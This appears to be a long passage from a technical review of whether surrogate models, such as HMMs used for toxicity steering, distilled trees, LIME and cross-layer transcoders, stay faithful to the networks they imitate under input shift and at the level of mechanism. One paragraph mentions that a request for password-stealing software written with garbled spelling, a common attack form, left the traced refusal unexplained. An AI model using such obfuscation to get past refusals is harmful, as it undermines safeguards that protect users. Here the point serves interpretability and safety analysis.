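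Recent work on classifiers is also mixed. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares four teacher-student pairs of image networks. Agreement was about the same for every pair, although only some students became significantly more accurate. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation reduced the divergence between teacher and student in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. It introduced some of the teachers' mistakes into the students but removed many more of the students' own.

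Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove in a simplified setting that imitation and performance can separate completely. The correct output t₀ depends on a factor that the teacher t leaves out, and the student s learns only from t. The two errors are

imitation error = ½ E[ (t − s)² ]

task error = ½ E[ (t₀ − s)² ]

Strengthening the missing factor doesn't change the teacher's outputs, so the student learns the same thing and its imitation error stays the same, but its task error rises. No measure of agreement between student and teacher could reveal this problem, because the teacher has it too. A good task score doesn't establish fidelity either, and *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating it as the default evidence that distillation has worked.

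### An HMM that starts from the network's own state

The students so far were neural networks, but an HMM has a much more restricted form. Yidou-Weng and colleagues show how this limits its predictions on ordinary text. They fitted an HMM to GPT-2 Large and gave the HMM the context "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" should make words such as "season" and "game" less likely to come next, but the HMM's predictions barely changed.

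Their hybrid, LTLA, instead estimates the HMM's hidden state with the help of GPT-2 Large, which represents the text so far as a list of 1,280 numbers. A single layer of weights, called the encoder, turns that list into a probability for each of the HMM's hidden states, and the HMM continues from there:

q(future | text so far) = Σ q_enc(z | text so far) · q(future | z), summed over the hidden states z

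The backward recursion still works because it involves only the second factor. The researchers trained the encoder and the HMM together on ten million texts of 32 tokens sampled from GPT-2 Large. They split each text at a random point and fitted the model to predict the second part from the first.

With the encoder, "coach" did make "season" and "game" more likely. On fresh samples, perplexity was 10–15% lower than for plain HMMs with the same number of states, or about 0.15 to 0.23 bits per token. For the next token alone, it was 60% lower, or about 1.3 bits. The advantage shrank for longer continuations, as expected if the starting state's influence gradually fades, as in the calm and heated example. These figures compare the two surrogates with each other, not with GPT-2 Large.

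Yidou-Weng and colleagues then used both surrogates to steer GPT-2 Large. In the first test, each sentence had to contain certain keywords. Both surrogates always met this requirement, because the automaton guarantees it. The hybrid's sentences overlapped more with human-written ones, scoring 0.321 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, against 0.290 for the plain HMM. The gain depended on the settings. With a limit of 20 tokens, the hybrid scored 0.303 with a simple encoder and 0.297 with a more powerful one, against 0.301 for the plain HMM.

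The second test was to avoid toxic text, using prompts that often lead to it:

| Method | Toxicity rate | Average of the worst scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.254 | 0.385 | 25.57 |
| Steered by a plain HMM | 0.016 | 0.163 | 29.83 |
| Steered by the hybrid | 0.015 | 0.152 | 29.81 |

In their main table, Yidou-Weng and colleagues call the first column "average toxicity". Weng and colleagues, whose TRACE system supplied the plain HMM's results, define it as the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. The second column is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts.

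Almost all the improvement came with the plain HMM, so closer imitation added little. Weng and colleagues used 10,000 prompts, so rates of 0.016 and 0.015 amount to 160 and 150 prompts with a toxic continuation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A setting that controls how strongly TRACE steers the text mattered more. Without it, the plain HMM's rate was 0.026.

They also compared two HMMs fitted to Gemma-2B, another language model. Steering with an HMM fitted to one million samples cut the toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.03, and steering with one fitted to ten million cut it to 0.02. They present this as evidence that a better HMM improves steering, but the weaker one achieved most of the reduction.

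A rough HMM may have been good enough because the classifier gives every token its own weight. A toxic word therefore gets a low score as soon as it becomes a candidate, whatever the HMM predicts about later words. Replacing the HMM's predictions with a constant would show how much they contribute.

### What the neural encoder costs

The LTLA hybrid loses some of the HMM's advantages. A plain HMM can calculate the chance of an insult even if one word of the prompt is unknown, by adding up the probabilities for each possible word. LTLA needs a complete prompt, so it would have to run GPT-2 Large once for each word that could fill the gap.

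LTLA's estimates can also contradict each other. In a plain HMM, the chance of an insult calculated before the next word is known equals the average of the chances after each possible next word, weighted by how likely that word is. LTLA's encoder makes a new estimate of the hidden state after every word, and the new estimates need not average out to the old one.

To save time, LTLA runs the encoder once on the text so far, then uses the HMM to update the state for each candidate token. If the candidates are "coach" and "employee", the predicted difference between their futures therefore comes from the HMM's tables, because the encoder processes a word only after it is chosen. Steering depends on comparing candidates, so this may be another reason why the better fit helped so little.

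The hybrid is also harder to inspect. With 4,096 hidden states, its encoder has about 5.2 million weights, and the encoder's input comes from the network that the surrogate was supposed to simplify. But the hybrid can use information that a plain HMM can't take in, such as an image, although the hidden state is still limited in how much it can carry. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used the hybrid to steer an image-captioning model. The average worst toxicity score fell from 0.249 to 0.188, while the captions' perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56.

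### High fidelity without the network's advantage

Eshbaugh's warning that a faithful surrogate can miss a network's advantage rests on tests with the linearity score, which is the R² of the best linear surrogate for a network. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The researcher then measured how well each model predicted the actual costs:

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
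| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's output, roughly the size of the network's whole lead over the ordinary linear model. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage was in the part the surrogate missed.

This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the ordinary linear model. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, the best linear fit to its outputs would also be the best linear fit to the data, and both linear models would score 0.78. The drop to 0.67 suggests that the network had a systematic error, such as a tendency to predict too low, and that the surrogate faithfully reproduced it.

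Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The network predicted prices better than its surrogate in those areas, but worse in the richest 10%, because its own errors grew there. The linearity score didn't reflect this change. It was about 0.65 in the middle group and nearly the same in the richest areas, though it fell to 0.29 in the poorest 10%.

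Linear surrogates can also have low fidelity on familiar inputs. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos varied the depth of the original network, LIME's R² often fell below 0.2 for networks with three or more hidden layers. Ordinary trees stopped improving or got worse after two or three layers. Greater depth doesn't always mean low fidelity, since LIME did well on their diabetes data with a network of four hidden layers.

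### Errors that a score leaves out

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, show how much the choice of measure matters. Concept-based explanations describe an image network's internal state as a mixture of a few concepts, such as "wheel" or "fur", and rate each concept's importance to each class. Checking such an explanation requires a surrogate that makes predictions from the concepts. Some earlier checks ignored the importances or scored only one class per image.

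Their measure, SURF, uses a simple surrogate that multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results. SURF then compares the surrogate's scores and probabilities with the network's for every class. The error in the probabilities is the total variation distance, averaged over images.

One test of SURF and two earlier measures used a network that classifies images into about 100 categories. The test started with a perfect explanation, taken directly from the weights of the network's last layer, and replaced its importances with random numbers. The surrogate still agreed with the network on the top class for 97.5% of images, but the total variation distance between their predicted probabilities was 0.86 out of a possible 1. This can happen if the network gives its top class a probability of 90%, while the surrogate gives that class 2% and each of the others nearly 1%.

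One earlier measure ignored the importances, so it still gave the randomised explanation a perfect score. Another earlier measure used a small trained network to turn the concepts back into an internal state. One version of it agreed with the original network on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 98% for a completely random one.

SURF's perfect score on the perfect explanation is expected, because its surrogate has the same form as the network's last layer. Its comparison of seven existing methods is more informative. Five matched the network's top class on more than 90% of images, but their total variation distances ranged from 0.20 to 0.88. The best was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. SURF applies only to the last layer, so a good score would not show how the network arrived at the concepts.

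### Why scores from different surrogates don't compare

A test on held-out data can measure average agreement precisely. If two models agree on 95% of 10,000 fresh inputs, the true rate for inputs from the same source is very likely within half a percentage point of 95%. The test doesn't show why they agree, and a high average may come mostly from the easy part of the task.

Chlenski and colleagues compared the confidence of two language models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, in answering "true" to true-or-false questions. The squared correlation was 0.66 over all the questions, but when they were split by correct answer, it was only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from both models leaning towards the right answer.

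Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a bank's network approves 95% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time, but κ is zero because chance agreement is also 95%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a κ of at least 0.8 to accept a simple rule as a faithful surrogate. The rule's probabilities must also correlate with the network's at 0.85 or higher, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's. All three measures are averaged over 49 datasets, so a rule can pass overall but fail on some of them. A fourth requirement excludes rules that match the undisturbed network but depend on parts of it that they don't name.

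Comparing different kinds of surrogate is harder, because researchers score them with different measures and on different inputs:

| Surrogate | Usual score | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | R² | Variants of one input |
| Distilled tree | Share of matching labels | Held-out data |
| Distilled network | Share of matching labels; divergence | Held-out data |
| HMM | Perplexity | Text sampled from the language model |
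| Concept-based explanation | Total variation distance, in SURF | Held-out images |

Two models can agree very well on one measure and very badly on another. Suppose f outputs 0.49 or 0.51 equally often, and g outputs 0.01 when f outputs 0.49 and 0.99 when f outputs 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, their labels always match, but R² is about −2,300.

R² also depends on how much f varies. An average squared error of 0.0025 gives an R² of 0.97 if f's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a small neighbourhood where the variance of f is 0.0025, the same error gives an R² of zero. A LIME explanation can therefore score worse than a global surrogate even when its errors are smaller. Replacement models have a different advantage, because they match the original's outputs partly by keeping much of the original network.

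A fair comparison would test every surrogate against the same original model, with the same inputs and query. For language models, the query could be the chance that a banned word appears in the next 50 tokens. Sampling many continuations from the original model would provide the reference estimate.

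## Experiments that change the inputs

Most of the scores in the previous section were measured on inputs similar to those used to fit the surrogate. A harder test is to fit the surrogate on one distribution of inputs and then, without refitting, compare it with the network on another. Few such tests have been published, and the clearest ones use networks that are tiny by today's standards.

### From one state to another

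Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, ran an early test on three datasets, each with two groups of people. The datasets cover 31,000 defendants released on bail by courts in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The original model, a five-layer neural network, predicted whether a defendant would commit a new crime while on bail, whether a student would graduate on time, or whether a patient had diabetes.

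The researchers fitted several surrogates on one group and counted how often each gave the same answer as the network, first on that group and then on the other. The surrogates included SHAP, which, like LIME, fits linear models around single inputs; MUSE, which fits if-then rules to the whole network; and ROPE, the researchers' own method.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
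| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

On the bail data, LIME disagreed with the network on 21% of defendants in the first state and 36% in the second. On the second school district, MUSE agreed with the network 51% of the time, about what a coin flip would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The results were similar when the original model was a random forest, boosted trees or a support vector machine.

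LIME's figures need some care because the researchers explained only a few representative defendants and gave every other defendant the linear model of the nearest representative. LIME normally fits a new explanation for each case. The drop in the second state therefore shows what happens when people reuse old explanations in a new place, where defendants may have been further from any representative. A fresh LIME explanation for each new defendant might have done better.

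A surrogate whose agreement with the network drops only slightly can still fit poorly. ROPE's single linear model lost only two percentage points on the bail data, but its agreement in the second state was lower than LIME's. A surrogate that always predicts "low risk", whatever the input, could lose nothing if the network makes that prediction equally often in both states. Agreement after the shift matters more than the size of the drop, and ROPE's rule sets had the highest agreement after it on all three datasets.

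### How ROPE prepares for a shift

Ordinary fitting chooses the surrogate with the lowest average loss on the data at hand. ROPE chooses the one whose loss is lowest under the worst shift in a permitted set Δ:

g = argmin over g in G of [ max over δ in Δ of E[ ℓ(g, f, x + δ) ] ]

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each feature, and the same δ applies to every input. Suppose surrogate A agrees with the network on 95% of the original data but only 60% under the worst permitted shift, while surrogate B agrees on 85% of the original data and 80% under its worst shift. Ordinary fitting picks A, while this rule, known as minimax, picks B.

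Lakkaraju and colleagues limit Δ so that no feature can change by more than δ_max and the sizes of all the changes can add up to at most s₀. If δ_max is 1 and s₀ is 2, a shift could move two features by one unit each or four features by half a unit each.

Finding the worst shift for a whole population is hard, so ROPE minimises something easier:

E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(g, f, x + δ) ]

Each input now gets its own worst change, so this quantity is never smaller than the loss under the worst single shift. It also covers shifts that alter the correlations between features, which adding the same δ to every input leaves unchanged. ROPE can therefore penalise a surrogate that relies on the wrong one of two correlated features.

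For a linear surrogate, the program takes one input at a time and uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which permitted change would raise the loss most. It then adjusts g to reduce the loss at the changed input, and repeats. Rule sets have no gradient, so the program instead tries several random changes to each input. It counts a rule as wrong about an input if the rule and the network disagree after any of those changes.

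The protection covers only the shifts in Δ, which someone has to specify in advance. Making Δ larger can increase the worst-case error, because a simple surrogate then has to fit more of the network's behaviour. Suppose f(x) = x², g must be a straight line, and all the original inputs are at zero. If Δ allows shifts of up to r in either direction, the smallest achievable worst-case error is r²/2, so doubling r quadruples the error.

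Nobody had specified the second state, district or county in advance, so ROPE did better there than its training guaranteed. It is less clear how much the minimax rule contributed, because ROPE's best version first divides the data into clusters and fits a separate rule set to each, and the study did not test the same clusters with ordinary fitting. ROPE's rule sets also beat MUSE on the original data, where robustness to shifts should bring no advantage, so something other than the minimax rule probably helped.

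The researchers also made synthetic data in which they could vary one property at a time. When they changed the correlations between features, ROPE's agreement fell by less than 10%, while agreement for LIME, SHAP and MUSE fell more. When they changed only the averages, LIME and SHAP did nearly as well as ROPE. But the labels in these datasets were random, so the networks had learned arbitrary patterns that may not resemble what a network learns from real data.

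### Nested brackets

Friedman and colleagues studied a task with an exact solution, which makes it easier to see why a surrogate fails. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers had to predict which closing bracket comes next, and the tests used closing brackets whose matching opening bracket came at least ten positions earlier.

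The transformers had two layers. The first seemed to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. It did this with attention, which gives every earlier position a weight by comparing a list of 32 numbers for that position with a list for the current one. The researchers simplified only this step and left the rest of the network alone, in three ways:

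- **Projection** keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most.
- **Clustering** replaces each list with the average of a group of similar lists.
- **One-hot attention** gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position and none to the others.

Projection and clustering depend on a sample of data, in this case 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, although the original still solved almost all of them. Anyone relying on the projected model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

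This result applies to ordinary inputs as well as unusual ones, because there are so many possible patterns that almost any fresh string from the training source has a new one. Friedman and colleagues tested such strings and got nearly the same results as on the long strings with new patterns. An ordinary test on fresh data would therefore have exposed the problem. The misleading results came from the strings with familiar patterns, which were unusually short, at most 30 brackets long.

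The original network was trained on strings with at most ten levels of nesting, so deeper strings were out of distribution. Its accuracy on them was about 75%. A projected model with eight dimensions made errors similar to the original's at shallow depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it failed on many brackets that the original got right.

### Why some simplifications do worse than the network and one does better

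Projection keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the sample, which are not always the ones needed for hard cases. In the bracket networks, one of the strongest directions separated odd depths from even ones. This helps with matching brackets, because a closing bracket and its partner are always an odd number of steps apart and the candidates in between alternate. But it can't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6. A short string may have only one plausible candidate, so knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough, but in longer strings the simplified model tended to pick a bracket two levels too high or too low.

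Removing the weaker directions that encode exact depth seemed harmless because they had little effect on the familiar strings. Sampling deeper strings before simplifying might help, as Friedman and colleagues suggest, but simplification can still remove an essential feature if it accounts for too little variation.

One-hot attention matched the original network closely on both familiar and new patterns, but on deeper strings it erred in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original. At these depths, the original often gave the correct bracket the highest attention weight but spread much of the rest over other positions. For example, the correct bracket might be round and get 40% of the weight, while two square brackets get 30% each. The original may then predict a square closing bracket, because the square brackets have 60% combined. One-hot attention uses only the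 position with the highest weight, so it correctly predicts a round one.

For safety, a surrogate that overestimates the network is usually worse than one that underestimates it. Underestimating wastes effort by predicting failures that don't happen. One-hot attention would have made the worse mistake, because it predicted success on strings where the network failed.

### Computer code

The same researchers then trained larger, four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions with up to three levels of nesting. They projected one attention head (a single unit of the attention mechanism) at a time and compared the simplified network with the original on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

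Agreement was lower on the other languages than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant. Deeper nesting had no visible effect, although it had a large effect on the bracket strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code contains other clues to the right bracket, so the network can tolerate some loss of precision in one head.

Results also differed greatly between kinds of character, which the average does not show. The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which depend mostly on nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. One head mattered especially for these repeated names. After the researchers cut it from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. The head appeared to copy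 whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text, which requires an exact match.

These comparisons counted only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. A simplified network can't do better than the original on those characters, so the code experiment could detect underestimates but not an overestimate like the one in the bracket experiment. Simplifying one head at a time also makes the surrogate look better than simplifying every head involved in a task would.

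### Adapting to new text

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this problem in language models in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They examine sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use to build replacement models. Both represent a network's internal state as a combination of directions from a fixed dictionary, which researchers fit to the states that ordinary text produces.

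Text of a different kind, such as text in another language, produces states that vary along different directions. Suppose the states for familiar text all lie along one line and the dictionary contains only that line. If the states for new text lie along a line at 30 degrees to the first, the dictionary fails to capture a quarter of their squared length, because sin²(30°) = 0.25. At 60 degrees, it fails to capture three quarters.

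Lim and colleagues correct this by rotating the dictionary towards the directions the new text uses and then adjusting it to fit the new states. The method needs no labels, and the same features stay active on each input. In their tests on several language models, it matched or beat every method that involved further training, including retraining on the new text. They judged success by how features affected the model's behaviour, which is closer to testing mechanism than to counting matching outputs. The correction needs a sample of the new text, so it only works for shifts that somebody has noticed.

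### Decision trees

Recent work on decision trees covers many changes in the input distribution, but none of it seems to fit a tree to a network on one population and then report how often the two agree on individual cases from another.

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, use trees to explain why a network's average prediction changes when the population does. A bank might see its approval rate fall, for example, and want to know which applicants are responsible. The average prediction of f for a population P is

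μ_P = Σ P(leaf) · (average of f in that leaf), summed over the leaves

This average can change because people move from one leaf to another, which the tree shows. It can also change because f's average within a leaf differs for the new people, which the tree can't explain. The researchers report the second part as a percentage of the total change.

One experiment on a diabetes dataset compared people with low and high risk from family history. The network's average prediction was 0.083 higher for the high-risk group. An ordinary surrogate tree with ten leaves left 73% of this change unexplained. A tree whose splits kept the network's average prediction in each leaf as similar as possible between the two groups left 8.1% unexplained. Across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, eight-leaf trees built this second way left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average, though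 some left considerably more.

Both kinds of tree were fitted to data from both groups. Even with data from the high-risk group, the ordinary tree missed most of the change, which suggests that adding new data is not enough if the fitting method is designed for a different purpose. Fitting the better trees requires data from the new population in advance, so their results don't show how well they would work on a third.

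A low unexplained percentage doesn't imply high fidelity either. Suppose that in both the original and new populations, f outputs 0.1 for half the people in a leaf and 0.9 for the other half. Its average is 0.5 in both, so nothing in that leaf is unexplained, but a tree that outputs 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for everyone there.

Decision trees that imitate a controller face another kind of shift, because once a tree takes control, its mistakes can lead to situations that the network would have avoided. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits such trees to 100,000 recorded pairs of situations and actions and measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. If a tree differs from the network in 1% of situations, and the differences are independent, it has a 63% chance of differing at least once within 100 steps. After that, the fidelity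 measured on the held-out pairs may no longer apply.

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, put a decision tree in control. In their simulated warehouse, the language model GPT-6 Luna reads a status report when a robot may be stuck and chooses whether to plan a new route, wait or call a person. The tree stores the model's answers as rules. After 200 practice layouts, the trees from three separate runs handled 96, 92 and 96 of 100 new layouts correctly without help from the language model.

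The new layouts came from the same generator as the practice ones, so the shift was mild. The study also measures task success, and the trees clearly didn't always act like the language model. On 20 layouts where the robot fails without help, the trees succeeded in 18.3 on average and the language model alone in 16.3. Some of the difference was deliberate, because the system drops a rule if replaying the simulation without it shows that the rule mostly didn't help.

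During practice, the system passes a report to the language model whenever no trusted rule covers it. This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar inputs, but it works only if the system recognises them. The tree describes each situation with 13 coarse features, such as whether the obstacle ahead is moving. A new hazard that changes none of these features would look familiar, so the tree would answer instead of the language model.

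### Hidden Markov models

No published work seems to have measured how well an HMM fitted to a language model agrees with that model on a different kind of text than the kind used for fitting. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested their HMM on fresh samples from the same source, and they fitted a separate HMM for image captions.

The nearest thing to evidence is a design choice in *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control*. The paper's system, Ctrl-R, uses Ctrl-G to steer a language model towards phrases such as "working backwards" during training on mathematics problems, in the hope that the model will learn the matching style of reasoning. Ctrl-G's HMM was fitted to general text so that it would suit many tasks, but Ctrl-R's was fitted to mathematics. *Learning Structured Reasoning* had the model write 500 tokens for each of 2,000 problems and repeated this 1,000 times.

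Their reason was the "substantial distribution shift" between ordinary text and mathematical reasoning, so people who use these surrogates expect them to lose fidelity on a new kind of text. They found that an HMM specialised in this way gave better control, but that is indirect evidence of a closer fit, and the developers don't report how well either HMM matched the model on either kind of text. The specialised HMM may also be worse than the general one outside mathematics.

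Ctrl-R does calculate numbers that could be turned into a proper test. For each steered text, it computes a weight w, the text's probability under the unsteered model divided by its probability under the steered one. If the HMM's estimates were perfect, the steered model would produce every acceptable text with probability f(text) / f(α), where f(α) is the chance that the unsteered model satisfies the constraint by itself. Every text would then have the same weight:

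w = f(text) / [ f(text) / f(α) ] = f(α)

For a given problem and constraint, any variation in w therefore comes from errors in the HMM.

In Ctrl-R's training runs, the weights ranged from below 10⁻⁷ to above 10⁻¹. This range doesn't cleanly measure the HMM's errors, because the runs mix different problems and constraints, each with its own f(α). However, the texts with the lowest weights were often nonsense. In one, the model correctly found the area of a triangle and then produced gibberish until it reached the required phrase "going back". Comparing weights within a single problem and constraint would show how much the HMM's errors contribute to the range.

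A direct test would also take little compute, because the language model already outputs its own probabilities as it generates text. Researchers could sample texts from the model using two kinds of prompts, such as encyclopedia articles and mathematics problems, and fit the HMM only to the first set. Comparing the Kullback-Leibler divergence per token on the two sets would show how much fidelity the HMM loses on the second.

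### From a chosen shift to an unforeseen one

If g and f disagree after even one shift in the inputs, that proves g is not a reliable stand-in for f everywhere. Agreement after a shift is evidence only about that shift and others like it.

It is also hard to tell which shifts will affect a surrogate in the same way. One-hot attention stayed faithful on new bracket patterns but not on deeper nesting, so testing only the new patterns would have missed the failure. In Java, however, deeper nesting did not reduce faithfulness. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices stayed about as faithful in the richest areas but became much less faithful in the poorest, although each test shifted the inputs to one end of the same income scale.

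Testing a surrogate on many shifts helps if future shifts come from the same collection. Suppose a surrogate passed on all of 250 randomly chosen combinations of a US state and a year. Treating the combinations as independent, a tester could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1.2% of such combinations. This bound doesn't cover a pandemic, a change in the law or a new way of filling in the form, and an attacker's inputs are even less like a random draw.

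The most informative input shifts target a suspected weakness. Friedman and colleagues knew that a correct solution to the bracket task had to track depth, so they tested greater depths. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large language model decides whether to follow a harmful request, so testers have much less to guide their choice of shifts.

Evaluators can at least withhold some shifts from the people who build the surrogate. The second state in the bail experiment was a fair test of ROPE because ROPE had not been trained on it. If developers adjust a surrogate until it passes on a particular shift, that shift effectively becomes part of the fitting data, and only a new shift can show whether the surrogate has improved more generally.

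## Tests of whether a surrogate computes the way the network does

A surrogate g can match the outputs of the network f, even on new kinds of text, without computing them by the same steps. Replacement models are the best surrogates for testing whether the steps match, because they keep the network's layers and imitate its parts one by one. Researchers can compare the two models at each step, and can change something inside both to see whether they respond alike.

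### Transcoders and replacement models

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a list of numbers called the internal state, which later layers use. An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, and many researchers think that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

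A transcoder imitates an MLP by predicting its output from its input, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts this with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the internal state it reads. Because a transcoder describes a step of the network's computation rather than what the network represents, it can predict the MLP's output correctly but compute it in a different way than the MLP does.

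Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the internal state at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

u_ℓ = JumpReLU( E_ℓ · x_ℓ )

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ · u_k, summed over the layers k from 1 to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the internal state at layer ℓ, u_ℓ lists how active each feature is, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are weight matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared prediction error and a penalty for active features.

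A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output and leaves attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer language model, using ten million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the CLT was trained on the original's internal states but receives states altered by its own earlier errors.

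Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small language model. Their prompts all follow fixed templates for storing and retrieving facts about a user, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even this agreement didn't mean the features they traced mattered to the network. For writing and reading memories, removing the ten main features changed the network's answer barely more than removing ten random ones.

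### A correction that guarantees a match

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its internal state, and freeze both. At each layer and position, they then add a correction equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's prediction.

The corrected model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrections add back whatever the transcoder misses. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, since the corrections would supply every MLP output. The match is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. It also fails once something changes, because the corrections are constants. If a change in the input lowered the MLP's output to 3 and the transcoder's prediction to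 3.5, the corrected model would still add 0.8 and give 4.3.

Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have effects but no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the network a request for password-stealing software, written with garbled spelling and capitalization. The network refused, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Attacks are often written this way, so the transcoder gave little information about a kind of input that safety teams especially need to understand.

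Freezing attention also leaves part of the computation unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not why the network attended to that word.

### Making the same change in both models

The local model matches the original by construction, so the informative test is to disturb both and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in their graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72 across 20 prompts. Part of this agreement is automatic because, with attention frozen, fixed weights determine one feature's direct effect on another. The experiment therefore tests indirect effects, such as whether feature A affects feature C through feature B.

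They also made the same change to the internal states of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, as would two responses of equal size pointing 37 degrees apart. The gap grew over the following layers, with larger errors in the size of the response than in its direction. Larger CLTs reconstructed the network's states more accurately but were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test, so measuring reconstruction error can't replace testing whether the mechanisms match.

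### A feature the network doesn't have

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can end up with the wrong mechanism. The network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it recovered these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, for example in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

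p · ReLU( λ p·x − b )

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When x equals p, p·x is 3, so the feature outputs p, which is correct. When the first three numbers of the input add up to 2 or less, the feature outputs zero. The feature has memorised p, although the network processes p like any other input.

The sparsity penalty encourages memorisation because the network's own method needs three active features to handle p, while the memorising feature handles it alone. The transcoder's ordinary features for the three numbers involved shifted so that they did not activate on p. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorisation depended on their product.

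Training text for real transcoders contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. Language models memorise some of these passages too, so a memorising feature in a transcoder may reflect memorisation in the model or only in the transcoder. Low error on the passage doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Matching the slopes

A small change to the input reveals the memorising feature. Starting from p, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises only y₁ in the network. In the example surrogate above, with no other feature active, the same change raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 0.1 each.

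A Jacobian is a table of these slopes, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output. For the first three numbers, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's has ones everywhere. The transcoder's error on p is zero, but six of these nine slopes are wrong.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

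‖ J_MLP − J_transcoder ‖²

Computing the full tables for a large network would take a lot of computation. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖², which is proportional to the full penalty on average. This is equivalent to shifting both models' inputs slightly in the same random direction and comparing how their outputs change. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature, though some of the other features remained slightly off.

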